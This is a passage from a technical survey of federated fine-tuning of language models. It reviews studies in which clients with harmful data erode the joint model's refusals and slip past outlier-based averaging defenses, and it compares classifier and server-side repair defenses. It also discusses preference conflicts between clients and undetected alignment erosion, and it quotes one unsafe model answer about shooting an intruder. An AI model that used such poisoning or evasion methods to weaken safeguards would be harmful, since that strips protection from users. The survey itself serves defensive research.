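A consortium may also have members whose data are entirely unsafe, through neglect or on purpose. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of such members. Each of ten clients had 500 examples, and three clients took part in each round. Safe clients held real users' conversations from LMSYS-Chat, and unsafe clients held harmful answers. The paper measured the percentage of safe responses on AdvBench in two ways: with a rule that looks for stock phrases, and with a judge model that assesses the whole exchange. Its MT-Bench scores cover first turns only.

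| Unsafe clients | Llama-3.1-8B: rule | Judge | MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B: rule | Judge | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 75.8 | 2.72 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 5.14 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 20.8 | 3.18 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 14.8 | 3.18 | 60.8 | 44.2 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 7.3 | 3.28 | 55.0 | 39.8 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 7.7 | 3.34 | 39.0 | 24.4 | 5.17 |

Two unsafe clients cut Llama's rule-based safety score by 30 points and the judge's score by 55. MT-Bench rose at the same time, so the model looked like a better assistant. But when the safe clients held WildChat conversations instead, two unsafe clients lowered MT-Bench from 4.17 to 3.78, and Qwen's scores hardly changed. Two Llama runs without unsafe clients, which appear to be repeats of each other, scored 2.72 and 2.90, so part of the rise may be noise. MT-Bench doesn't reliably rise when safety falls, but it can't be relied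 on to reveal the loss of safety either.

A single unsafe client can make a model much less safe. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with Llama2-7B in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. With WildChat as the safe data, the rule-based score was 79.0% when none of the ten clients were unsafe, 54.8% when one was, 36.2% with two and 38.7% with three. Much of the loss came from the first two unsafe clients, a larger effect than simple dilution would suggest.

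These models probably had weak refusals to begin with. Ye, Chai and colleagues started from the plain pretrained Llama2-7B, so it had to learn to refuse largely from the safe clients' conversations. An experiment with code supports this. Without unsafe clients, the model scored 82.9% when all of the safe clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat conversations, and 60.0% when programming exercises replaced half of those conversations. No client held harmful answers in either run, and all the safe clients had the same mixture, so neither harmful content nor a mismatch between clients can explain the drop. The score most likely fell because the model saw fewer examples of refusals.

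If a consortium starts from a pretrained model and relies on members' records to make it safe, harmless data can still leave the model with weak refusals. This can happen when a member is a bank or software firm whose records consist of code or compliance notes.

### Outlier-resistant averaging

The traditional defense against bad clients is an averaging rule that gives less weight to unusual updates. For example, a trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest, so three clients' values of 2, 3 and 10 give 3 instead of 5. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others. DnC finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes the clients whose updates are outliers in that direction.

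These rules rely on harmful updates looking unusual, but in these experiments they often don't. Ye, Chai and colleagues point out that safe and unsafe clients teach a model much the same skill, answering questions directly and in detail. They compared updates from ten clients, six with safe data from three sources and four with unsafe data from two. When grouped by similarity, the updates did not form separate clusters for safe and unsafe clients. Krum, which is closely related to Multi-Krum, gave zero weight to two of the safe clients.

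The assumption that most clients in a round are safe can also fail. If three of ten clients are unsafe and the server picks three at random each round, unsafe clients will outnumber safe ones in about 18% of rounds, making any safe update the outlier.

Tao and colleagues compared such rules with a classifier trained to recognize harmful updates. The table gives the rule-based safety score with three unsafe clients in ten and LMSYS-Chat as the safe data:

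| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 60.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| DnC | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Classifier on every local step | 88.9 | 70.4 |
| Classifier on the final update | 84.4 | 69.0 |
| Classifier on a separate copy | 91.9 | 97.9 |

On Llama, no outlier-resistant rule came close to the 90.8% that the model reached without unsafe clients. With WildChat as the safe data, Multi-Krum lowered the safety score from 49.4% to 46.0%. The rules did help on Qwen, where DnC beat two of the three classifier versions by about ten points. But DnC also lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.15 to 4.58, so some of that safety came from making the model less helpful.

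### A classifier for updates

The classifier is simple. It takes the change in the LoRA $B$ matrices of the model's first layer, scales this to a standard length as $\tilde{x}$, and computes

$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

where $a$ and $c$ come from training on labeled updates. A score of 0.8 or more counts as harmful.

In the most successful version, each client trains a second LoRA module for inspection. The server leaves this module out of the average, and its learning rate stays constant, so its updates remain comparable as the joint model changes. If the classifier flags a share $\rho$ of the module's local steps, the server multiplies the client's weight by $(1-\rho)^7$. A client with one flagged step in ten keeps 48% of its weight, and a client with three in ten keeps 8%. If this factor averages less than 0.2 across the round's clients, the server skips the round.

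In tests with three unsafe clients, this version flagged every step from unsafe clients and none from safe clients. The version that inspects only the final update also caught every unsafe client, but wrongly flagged up to 7.5% of safe updates. With five unsafe clients, its false-alarm rate reached 17%.

The near-perfect detection is less surprising given that Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on updates from the same four data sources they used in the tests, though with different examples. A real server would have to detect harmful data from sources that were not used to train the classifier. The method also requires a new classifier for each base model, and all clients must start from the same random LoRA values as the classifier's training runs. The separate copy doubles the memory needed, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes in their measurements, and the clients train it themselves. A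 client unaware that its records were harmful would train the copy on them as intended, but a dishonest client could use harmless data instead.

False alarms are the larger worry for institutions with mismatched data. The safe clients in each of these tests drew on a single source of conversations. Nobody tested whether the classifier would flag a lone hospital among banks as harmful merely because its records are different.

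### When the harmful topic changes

Data drift makes detection harder. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained ten clients, three of them unsafe, on four safety topics in turn: physical dangers, privacy, deception and digital security. The figures are average rule-based safety scores over all topics covered so far.

| Method | After topic 1 | After topic 2 | After topic 3 | After topic 4 |
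|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.6 | 59.7 | 45.5 | 53.8 |
| FLAME, an outlier filter | 64.3 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
| Safe-FedLLM, every local step | 84.4 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 90.8 |
| Safe-FedLLM, separate copy | 53.4 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 92.1 |
| Safe-FCL | 90.4 | 93.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |

The step-by-step classifier lost 34 points on deception, the third topic, and then recovered. The separate copy did little better than FedAvg on the first topic. FedAvg, which has no classifier, also dropped on deception, so staying safe may be harder on that topic. But a method that works on three topics out of four would still let an unsafe model reach the clients for a hundred rounds.

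Safe-FCL retrains the classifier for each new topic. To keep what it has learned about earlier ones, the server removes the part of every change that lies along directions important for those topics. It also adjusts each LoRA module's contribution separately, by the factor

$$g = \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,(1-s)\,d\big)$$

Here $s$ is the client's safety score, $d$ measures how far the module's update departs from past updates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the client looks entirely safe, $s$ is 1 and the factor is 1, however unusual the update. This suits mismatched data better than a rule that penalizes every outlier. But if the classifier wrongly gives the lone hospital a low safety score, the factor will penalize it again for its unusual records.

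By the end, Safe-FCL led the separate copy by only 0.4 points, so its advantage lies in the earlier stages. The server also needs labeled examples of safe and harmful updates on each new topic to retrain the classifier, and a consortium may not have these when the topic first appears.

### Safety training on the server

The server can also leave the clients' updates unchanged and repair the joint model afterwards. Ye, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned the final model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples that paired harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. They tried three sources for these examples: existing datasets, a separate language model, and the joint model. The table shows the results when three in ten clients were unsafe.

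| Model | LMSYS-Chat: rule | Judge | MT-Bench | WildChat: rule | Judge | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe clients | 82.9 | 66.2 | 4.19 | 79.0 | 43.3 | 4.75 |
| Three unsafe clients | 49.8 | 26.0 | 4.14 | 38.7 | 12.3 | 4.54 |
| Repaired with existing data | 68.7 | 44.2 | 4.11 | 57.3 | 17.5 | 4.85 |
| Repaired with a separate model's data | 77.3 | 84.2 | 4.23 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 4.33 |
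| Repaired with the joint model's own data | 62.7 | 72.9 | 3.73 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 4.39 |

Examples from a separate model worked best on both safety measures. With 50 and 100 clients, the same repair also raised the rule-based score from about 40% to about 80%. It lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.2 points on WildChat, and by 0.4 points on LMSYS-Chat when the joint model wrote its own examples.

The repaired models were sometimes safer than the model that had no unsafe clients, but safety training also helps an undamaged model, so this does not mean that the repair more than undid the damage. On WildChat without unsafe clients, safety training raised the judge's score from 43.3% to 74.6%. The repair adds refusals whether or not any clients were unsafe, which is convenient for a consortium because the server doesn't have to find out who held the harmful records.

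Noh and Baek instead repaired the model on the server in every round. They used constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. Fifty training steps per round raised the share of safe responses on AdvBench from 72.5% to 96.2% and the MT-Bench score from 2.7 to 5.8, still below the starting model's 6.8. Adding the clients' filter changed the AdvBench figure by only 0.1 points, so nearly all the improvement came from the server.

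Neither study tested whether the repaired models refuse safe requests, a problem seen in the single-trainer models that were trained only on refusals. The MT-Bench scores rule out only the possibility that the repaired models refuse nearly all requests.

### The same records, split differently

No published experiment appears to hold the records fixed, vary only how they are split among clients, and measure refusals. In the tests with unsafe clients, each additional unsafe client replaces 500 safe examples with 500 harmful ones, so the data's content changes along with the mismatch. Noh and Baek tested only an even split. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) come closest in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. They vary how many clients hold bad examples, but the total amount of bad data also changes, and they study hidden triggers rather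 than refusals.

Harmful answers made up 30% of the data both in Noh and Baek's even split, where the rule-based score fell by 27 points, and in Tao and colleagues' test with three unsafe clients, where it fell by 39. The 12-point difference can't be attributed to the split, because the studies used different collections of harmful answers and different baselines. Noh and Baek measured the drop from a chat model before training, while Tao and colleagues measured it from a federated run on safe data.

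The missing experiment would take little compute. It would consist of two runs, each with ten clients holding 500 examples apiece, and 1,500 of the 5,000 examples would have harmful answers. In the first run, three clients would hold all the harmful examples and nothing else, while in the second, every client would hold 150 of them. All ten clients should take part in every round, because if three were picked at random, the harmful share of a round would vary between zero and 100% in the first run but stay at 30% in the second.

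Client drift theory suggests that the two splits would give similar results with ten local steps per round and small LoRA updates, but that longer local training could make the results differ.

The way harmful answers are distributed among clients would affect which defenses can work, even if refusals fell equally in each case. A server can reduce the weight of three unsafe clients if it can identify them. If every client has the same share of harmful answers, reweighting can't remove the damage because all the updates are equally affected. The consortium then has to filter records before training or repair the joint model afterwards.

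## Experiments in which clients prefer different answers

The experiments on refusals treated a harmful answer as an error in any client's data and aimed to remove it or repair its effects. Many differences between institutions, however, are not errors. If a bank prefers short, cautious replies and a software firm prefers long ones, both sets of records are correct, and filtering out either set would ignore that client's preference.

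When clients' data differ in topic, the prompt usually shows which client's knowledge the model needs. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which clients attach opposite labels to the same pair of responses. The input is then identical for both clients, so a model given only that input cannot satisfy both, however large it is.

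### Two clients and one pair of answers

The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also assumes, links the probability $P$ of preferring answer A to answer B to the gap between their rewards:

$$P = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose the software firm prefers a long answer A with probability 0.9, the bank prefers it with probability 0.2, and both have made the same number of comparisons. Fitted separately, their reward gaps are 2.20 and −1.39. In the pooled data, A wins 55% of comparisons, which gives a gap of 0.20. If each client learns its own gap and the server averages the two, the result is 0.41, which corresponds to a 0.60 probability of preferring A.

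| Reward model | Gap | Probability of preferring A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client's own | 2.20 and −1.39 | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.413 |
| Trained on pooled data | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.688 |
| Average of the two gaps | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Neither client is well served. Most of the increase, from 0.413 to 0.688, comes from the clients' disagreement and remains even when the data are pooled. The small further increase to 0.693 is due to client drift, which a correction such as SCAFFOLD could remove. Matching the pooled baseline therefore achieves little when clients' preferences conflict.

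A language model trained on such a reward can be more one-sided than the reward. Under the formula for the optimal solution that DPO relies on, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the pooled gap of 0.20 makes A, the long answer, about seven times as likely as B. The bank therefore gets the long answer 88% of the time, although it rejects that answer in four out of five comparisons.

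### Shared and clustered selectors

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates learning preferences from training the assistant. In its method, FedBis, each client trains a selector, a language model that reads a prompt with two answers and picks one. Clients train on every pair in both orders, so that an answer's position doesn't indicate whether it is preferred. The server averages the selectors into a joint selector and generates answers to its own prompts. It then uses the joint selector to choose between the answers and trains the assistant on those choices with DPO.

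FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors instead of one. Each client tests all of them on held-out comparisons and joins the cluster of the selector that best predicts its choices, while the server keeps the clusters equal in size. The selectors then label the server's answers by majority vote. Clustering reduces conflict while the selectors are training, but the method still produces only one assistant. When there are three selectors, one that disagrees with the other two is outvoted.

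The summarisation test had 53 clients, each a real annotator. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the assistant's summary to a human one. Before this training, the rates were 67.3% for Gemma-2B and 76.8% for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Selector model | Gemma-2B, one selector | Gemma-2B, three | LLaMA-2-7B, one selector | LLaMA-2-7B, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | 86.7 | 78.5 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
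| Gemma, 2B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | 82.6 | 81.9 | 91.9 | 90.8 |

A single selector performed best in four of the six comparisons. Wu and colleagues explain that the annotators had met regularly to reach a consensus, so clustering had little disagreement to resolve.

Their question-answering test also lacks clients who prefer different answers. It spreads 18 Reddit topic areas unevenly over 200 clients and uses the number of likes as the preference, so the clients differ in subject, but the labels reflect the taste of Reddit's readers. With the best source of prompts, LLaMA-2 won 5.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 using three selectors and 5.3% using one, while Gemma won 4.0% using three and 4.6% using one. The uncertainty on each figure is about 0.3 percentage points.

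Those prompts came mostly from SafeRLHF, a collection made for safety training. A selector trained on Reddit likes therefore picked which answers to safety-related prompts the assistant should imitate. Win rates on general instructions don't measure how this affected refusals.

### Balancing two aims inside each client

A single client can also want two things that conflict. In *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026), every client scores its model's answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness with two public reward models. Each score yields a gradient $g_j$, and the client combines them with weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1:

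$$\min_\lambda\; \Big\lVert \sum_j \lambda_j g_j \Big\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \lambda \rVert^2$$

The first term gives the shortest combination of the gradients, which improves both scores if any direction can. The client sends the server one ordinary update, while older methods send a separate gradient for each objective.

The second term is needed because the weights can be unstable. Suppose the gradients for the two aims are single numbers, 1.00 and 1.01. The shortest combination puts all the weight on the first aim. If sampling noise swaps the two numbers at another client, that client puts all its weight on the second. Nourzad and colleagues call this disagreement drift. The name is slightly misleading because the effect comes from noise and occurs even among clients with identical data and values. With γ at 0.05, the clients' weights on the first aim become 0.60 and 0.40 instead of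 1 and 0. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to $1/(\gamma\sqrt{B})$ for batches of $B$ prompts, so quadrupling the batch size halves the bound.

Clients' weights can diverge without their models diverging. In this small example, both clients still move by 1.00 whichever aim gets the weight. But in a test with two clients, training without the second term also ended with lower rewards. The term pulls the clients' weights toward each other and toward an equal weighting of the aims. A run with fixed equal weights would show which effect helped.

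Nourzad and colleagues also gave half of their eight clients a different reward model for helpfulness, and training went almost the same way. This is encouraging for institutions that measure quality differently, but both reward models were still meant to measure helpfulness.

Harmlessness improved much less than helpfulness. With two clients and Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, while harmlessness rose only from 0.08 to 0.11. FIRM also lets trainers give more weight to either aim. When a user asked about shooting an intruder, the version weighted toward harmlessness answered no and suggested calling the police. The version weighted toward helpfulness began "Certainly, you can shoot them" and added cautions afterwards. This is a single example, but it shows that the weighting can change the advice itself as well as its tone.

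### Combining the groups' rewards

Survey respondents in different countries hold different opinions, and three related papers use them as clients. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used FedAvg to train a small predictor that estimates, from a few of a group's survey answers, how the group would divide on other questions. They report 46% faster convergence than with pooled data, based on 634 rounds of federated training compared with 1,180 passes over the pooled data. But each round included six local passes, so federated training took more than three times as many passes.

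The predictor then supplies rewards for training an assistant. The server's model answers survey questions, each group's copy of the predictor scores the answers, and the server combines the scores into one reward for reinforcement learning. The server can take the average, which lets a badly served group disappear among the others, or the minimum, which ignores everyone else. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose weights that adapt to each group's past rewards:

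$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

where $h_g$ is a running average of the group's rewards. With two groups at 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the rule returns to a plain average.

In the harder of the two APPA tasks, the model ranks the answer options by popularity. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for placing the most popular options correctly. The reported scores are for the worst-served group. The model first learns the most common answer across all groups in a supervised stage, then is trained with reinforcement learning.

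| Survey and model | Original model | After supervised stage | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
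| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging, which matches the first row. But in that row, the supervised stage had already lowered the group's score. Averaging recovered a little of the loss, and APPA finished only 0.027 above the original model. Among US demographic groups, no rule improved the score of Gemma's or Qwen's worst-served group beyond the supervised stage, and the minimum rule beat APPA with two of the three models. The adaptive rule seems useful for the country data, but its benefit elsewhere is unproven.

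An earlier test of nearly the same rule was less favorable. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the adaptive rule had the highest average ranking score, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging, but it scored lower than plain averaging for the worst-served group, 0.45 against 0.47. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst group's score, but its results table lists it as the average.

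All these scores measure agreement with the predictor's estimates, which are the target in both training and testing, so they would not reveal the predictor's mistakes about a country. Srewa and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

When two clients prefer opposite answers, none of the rules can satisfy both. If we center each client's rewards on zero, answer A is worth 1.10 to the software firm and −0.69 to the bank, while answer B is worth −1.10 to the firm and 0.69 to the bank. Maximizing the average reward selects A. Maximizing the minimum reward also selects A, because the bank loses less from A than the firm would from B. An adaptive rule might switch to B once the bank had fallen far enough behind, but then the firm would lose.

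### Personal reward models

Kim and colleagues asked whether clients with opposite preferences should share even a starting model. They simulated 40 clients in four groups. Each group wanted either elementary or PhD-level answers and either humorous or serious ones. Every client received a reward model and trained it briefly on its own comparisons. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that the models predicted correctly after 200 rounds of joint training.

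| Starting model | Equal groups: before | After 10 local steps | Unequal groups: before | After 10 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 50.5 | 52.2 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| One pooled model per true group | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| One federated model | 50.4 | 93.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| One federated model, groups sampled evenly | | | 55.0 | 92.4 |

With equal groups, the federated model was no better than guessing, but after ten local training steps it was the best model. Kim and colleagues explain that all clients' models must detect the same feature, such as humor, and differ only in whether they reward it. Averaging the models strengthens their shared ability to detect the feature and cancels their opposing preferences. The federated model's reward gaps averaged about 2.4 in either direction, compared with 16 for the pooled model, so a few steps could reverse them.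 Here separate local training gave a better starting point than pooling, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory of drift.

When two groups had 15 clients each and the other two had five each, the majority's preferences no longer canceled out and the advantage disappeared. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, first sorts clients by which of several trial models best predicts their choices, then draws participants evenly from the resulting groups. In the simulation, it recovered the four true groups exactly. Its benefit is mainly speed, since after 400 rounds instead of 200, ordinary FedAvg reached 90.6% within ten local steps and 93.8% within 80, the same as FedGD.

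Differences were smaller among 34 real annotators from the summarisation dataset that Wu and colleagues describe as the product of consensus meetings. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 local steps, annotators who trained alone reached 54.6%, compared with 63.0% for those who started from FedAvg and 64.4% for those who started from FedGD. Joining clearly helped on average, but FedGD's 1.4-point lead over FedAvg could be chance, because it comes from a single random seed and 50 test comparisons per annotator.

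In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe each client by a vector $z$, which an encoder infers from the answers the client chose and rejected. For clients with little data, the method also uses the vectors of similar clients, and an extra loss pulls the vectors toward two separate prototypes. The selector adjusts its scores for the two answers by an amount that depends on $z$, and the server trains one assistant that also takes $z$ as input.

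Half of the clients held only comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half held only comparisons about harmlessness. With ten clients and Gemma-2B, a judge preferred the personalised answers to a frozen model's answers 73.2% of the time for helpfulness and 96.3% for harmlessness, compared with 51.7% and 82.5% for FedBiscuit. The personalised method's scores were only two to three points lower for clients absent from training, whose vectors came from their own comparisons without further training.

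The size of this gain is clearer than its cause. For a fixed $z$, the published formula adds the same adjustment whatever the two answers contain, so this adjustment alone cannot represent a preference for helpful content. The method also had an advantage because its two prototypes matched the two kinds of client in the simulation.

In one test, as the share of clients holding harmlessness comparisons rose from 20% to 80%, FedBiscuit's harmlessness win rate with Qwen-2 rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, and its helpfulness rate fell from 51.2% to 44.2%. A shared model therefore becomes somewhat more or less cautious depending on which clients join, even if nobody intends it.

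### Different rewards, and how much each client counts

Reasoning models often learn through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave all clients a common reward for correct answers and let the other rewards differ, such as those for the format of the reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for plain averaging and then for the paper's own method.

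| Clients | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same rewards | 73.3, 73.7 | 64.5, 66.9 | 54.9, 54.9 |
| Same dataset, different extra rewards | 72.9, 74.9 | 65.8, 67.0 | 53.7, 55.5 |
| Different datasets and rewards | 72.3, 72.4 | 62.6, 64.8 | 50.6, 52.4 |

The first two rows differ only in the rewards, so this is one of the cleaner experiments on mismatch. Under plain averaging, accuracy changed by −0.4, +1.3 and −1.2 points, and the last of these is a difference of two programming problems. Giving clients different extra rewards therefore did almost no harm while they shared the main one. FedMOA's gain on MATH was larger when all clients had the same rewards, so the method may improve training in general rather than by handling mismatch.

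FedMOA also departs from FedAvg's practice of weighting clients by how much data they hold. This weighting is hard to justify for preferences, because the number of comparisons reflects how often a client was asked, not how reliable or relevant its judgments are. If the software firm had nine times as many comparisons as the bank, the pooled preference for A would rise from 0.55 to 0.83 even though neither client's preferences had changed. FedGD avoids this by weighting each group of clients equally, although it still weights clients by data size within a group.

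In FedMOA, clients shift weight among their rewards during training. The server treats a low weight on accuracy as a sign that a client has nearly finished learning to answer accurately, and gives that client more influence within its task. A client with an accuracy weight of 0.3 gets about four times the influence of one at 0.5, and a client at 0.1 would get about 3,000 times the influence of one at 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that the weight also falls when a client's gradients keep changing direction. The rule could therefore give the most influence to a client whose training is merely erratic. Across tasks, FedMOA still weights by data size.

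### One policy, group policies or personal models

A single shared policy is easiest to justify when clients mostly agree, as the summarisation annotators did. FedBis then uses every client's comparisons, and the consortium has only one model to test. When clients disagree, a shared policy will give some of them answers they dislike, and the aggregation rule only determines which clients are affected.

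Group models avoid that compromise and work without local training. In the simulation, they predicted 92% of choices from the start. But Kim and colleagues supplied the true groups, which a real consortium would have to discover. Each group model also learns from only part of the data. On the real annotators, clients that started from FedBiscuit's group selectors ended at 57.1%, compared with 61.0% for clients that started from one pooled model.

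Personal models did better in these tests, but they require comparisons from every client and a separate model for each. Kim and colleagues measured only how well reward models predict choices, and better predictions do not guarantee that an assistant trained with the reward model will write better replies.

The conflict exists partly because the model's input does not identify the client. If the bank's prompts began with an instruction to be brief, the two clients' inputs would differ, and one policy could in principle satisfy both. The vector $z$ also distinguishes the clients, but numerically. A written instruction costs almost nothing, so a consortium ought to confirm that personal models outperform it before paying for them.

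### Which behaviors should stay common

Answers can differ between clients in length, humor and reading level without much risk, but every client's model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The three approaches do little to protect that refusal. With a shared policy, a majority of clients could train the refusal away for everyone. With group models, a careless group could remove it from its own model, and a single client could do the same with a personal model.

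FedGD shows the problem most clearly. Its starting model is good because it distinguishes between two answers without strongly favoring either, so ten training steps are enough to establish a preference. If clients disagreed about refusals as they did about humor, the same process would produce a model that can recognise a refusal but has no firm tendency to refuse. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their explanation.

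Koo and colleagues treat harmlessness as a preference that some clients have and others lack. They acknowledge that extreme personalisation could reinforce harmful biases and call for safety guardrails. They don't report separate scores for the two kinds of client, so their results can't show whether an assistant personalised for helpfulness still avoids harm. In FIRM, every client trains on harmlessness, but the weight given to it is adjustable, and Nourzad and colleagues warn that malicious users could misuse this setting to undermine safety. Srewa and colleagues write that the problem of balancing openness to diverse values with ethical limits remains largely unaddressed.

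FedMOA uses one common reward alongside private ones, and it could be adapted by making safety the common reward. The weight on safety would have to stay fixed, since the method otherwise lowers the weight of any reward that seems close to its maximum. Clients could still differ on borderline requests, such as questions about overdoses that a hospital needs answered but a bank's assistant has no reason to answer.

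Personalisation comes after joint training, so it could weaken refusals that the joint model learned from shared safety data. The safest plan is probably to include the same refusal examples in each client's final local training.

Most of the tests here have little bearing on safety. In a typical survey item, the model predicts how people would divide over Germany's influence in the European Union, giving four numbers or a ranking of four letters. A model could match every country perfectly and still help with any harmful request. The tests on simulated styles, summaries, mathematics and code are no more informative about safety. The two studies with harmlessness data come closer, but they report a reward model's score or a win rate against a frozen model rather than how often the model refuses harmful requests.

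A direct test would compare clients that disagree only about style with clients that also disagree about when to refuse. It would evaluate each personalised model separately on AdvBench and XSTest, because an average over clients could hide a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

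## Surveys and reports from practice: who checks the joint model

An average over clients can hide a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests, and in a real consortium an average may be all that the server receives. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, call such hidden losses silent failures. They argue that the measures that protect clients' data also make these losses hard to detect, and they distinguish six kinds:

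| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Amplified bias | The joint model treats demographic groups more unequally than the starting model did |
| Confidence miscalibration | The model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right |
| Fairness collapse | Quality becomes much more uneven across clients |
| Adaptation misalignment | One round of local training damages general abilities or safety |
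| Out-of-domain degradation | A client's version does much worse on other clients' data |
| Alignment erosion | Safety, persona or factual reliability declines over many rounds while task accuracy stays high |

### Twelve benchmarks

To find out whether existing tests would catch these failures, Oh and Bui rated six federated benchmarks and six for models trained in one place. They rated whether each benchmark measures each failure directly, partly or not at all. They call the twelve benchmarks representative but give no rule for choosing them. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgment, and they published their worksheets so that others can check the ratings.

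The federated benchmarks mostly measure accuracy and how well training works with uneven data or unreliable devices. The centralized ones, such as HarmBench and DecodingTrust, measure behavior, including toxicity, bias and responses to jailbreaks. Four of the six centralized benchmarks measure alignment erosion directly, but none of the federated ones do. FedLLM-Bench, which scores refusals on AdvBench, is rated as measuring it partially.

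The choice of benchmarks makes the gap look wider than it is. FedLLM-Bench is the only one of the six federated benchmarks that explicitly covers fine-tuning of large language models, so the others could hardly have measured refusals. OpenFedLLM, which tested refusals in 2024, is not among the twelve. Still, safety seems to get less attention than efficiency. The analysis of challenges in Wu and colleagues' survey of federated fine-tuning covers communication, uneven data, memory and computation, but not the loss of refusals.

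Oh and Bui also argue that centralized benchmarks need a kind of access to the model that federated privacy rules out. That is true of a client's local version, but the server normally holds the joint model and can run HarmBench on it. The gap is in testing each client's local version on the kinds of request its users make.

### Alignment erosion

Oh and Bui define erosion with a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how well a model complies with a behavioral rule $c$, such as refusing to help with a crime. A reward model assigns the score. Erosion occurs when client $k$'s version complies less than the starting model:

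$$S(\mathcal{F}_k, c) < S(\mathcal{F}_{\text{pre}}, c)$$

For example, a hospital's model might still answer 90% of billing questions correctly while its compliance falls from 0.95 to 0.80.

Oh and Bui argue that small losses can build up because each round starts from the previous round's average. If compliance fell by 0.005 in every round, it would drop from 0.95 to 0.45 after 100 rounds. They trained no models, so they did not measure this effect, and the losses could level off as clients finish learning from their data. If compliance fell by 0.005 in the first round and each later loss were 10% smaller than the one before, the total loss would never exceed 0.05. The single-trainer experiments by Fraser and colleagues are inconclusive, because further passes over the data made some models more harmful and left others unchanged.

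A consortium could check for a loss of safety by testing the joint model on the same harmful requests after every round. It should compare each result with the starting model's result as well as the previous round's. A loss of 0.005 is only two or three of AdvBench's 520 requests, which is too few to distinguish from noise, but a loss of 0.05 would be visible.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets a server add up clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Clients have reason to want this because updates can reveal records. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* cites work in which shared gradients exposed large parts of the training data. Secure aggregation is possible because, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out, averaging requires only sums.

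A common way to do this is to have each pair of clients agree on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the hospital's value for one parameter is 4, the bank's is 7 and the software firm's is 1. The hospital and the bank agree on 20, the hospital and the firm on 35, and the bank and the firm on 50.

| Client | Calculation | What the server receives |
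|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 + 20 + 35 | 59 |
| Bank | 7 − 20 + 50 | 37 |
| Software firm | 1 − 35 − 50 | −84 |
| Sum | 4 + 7 + 1 | 12 |

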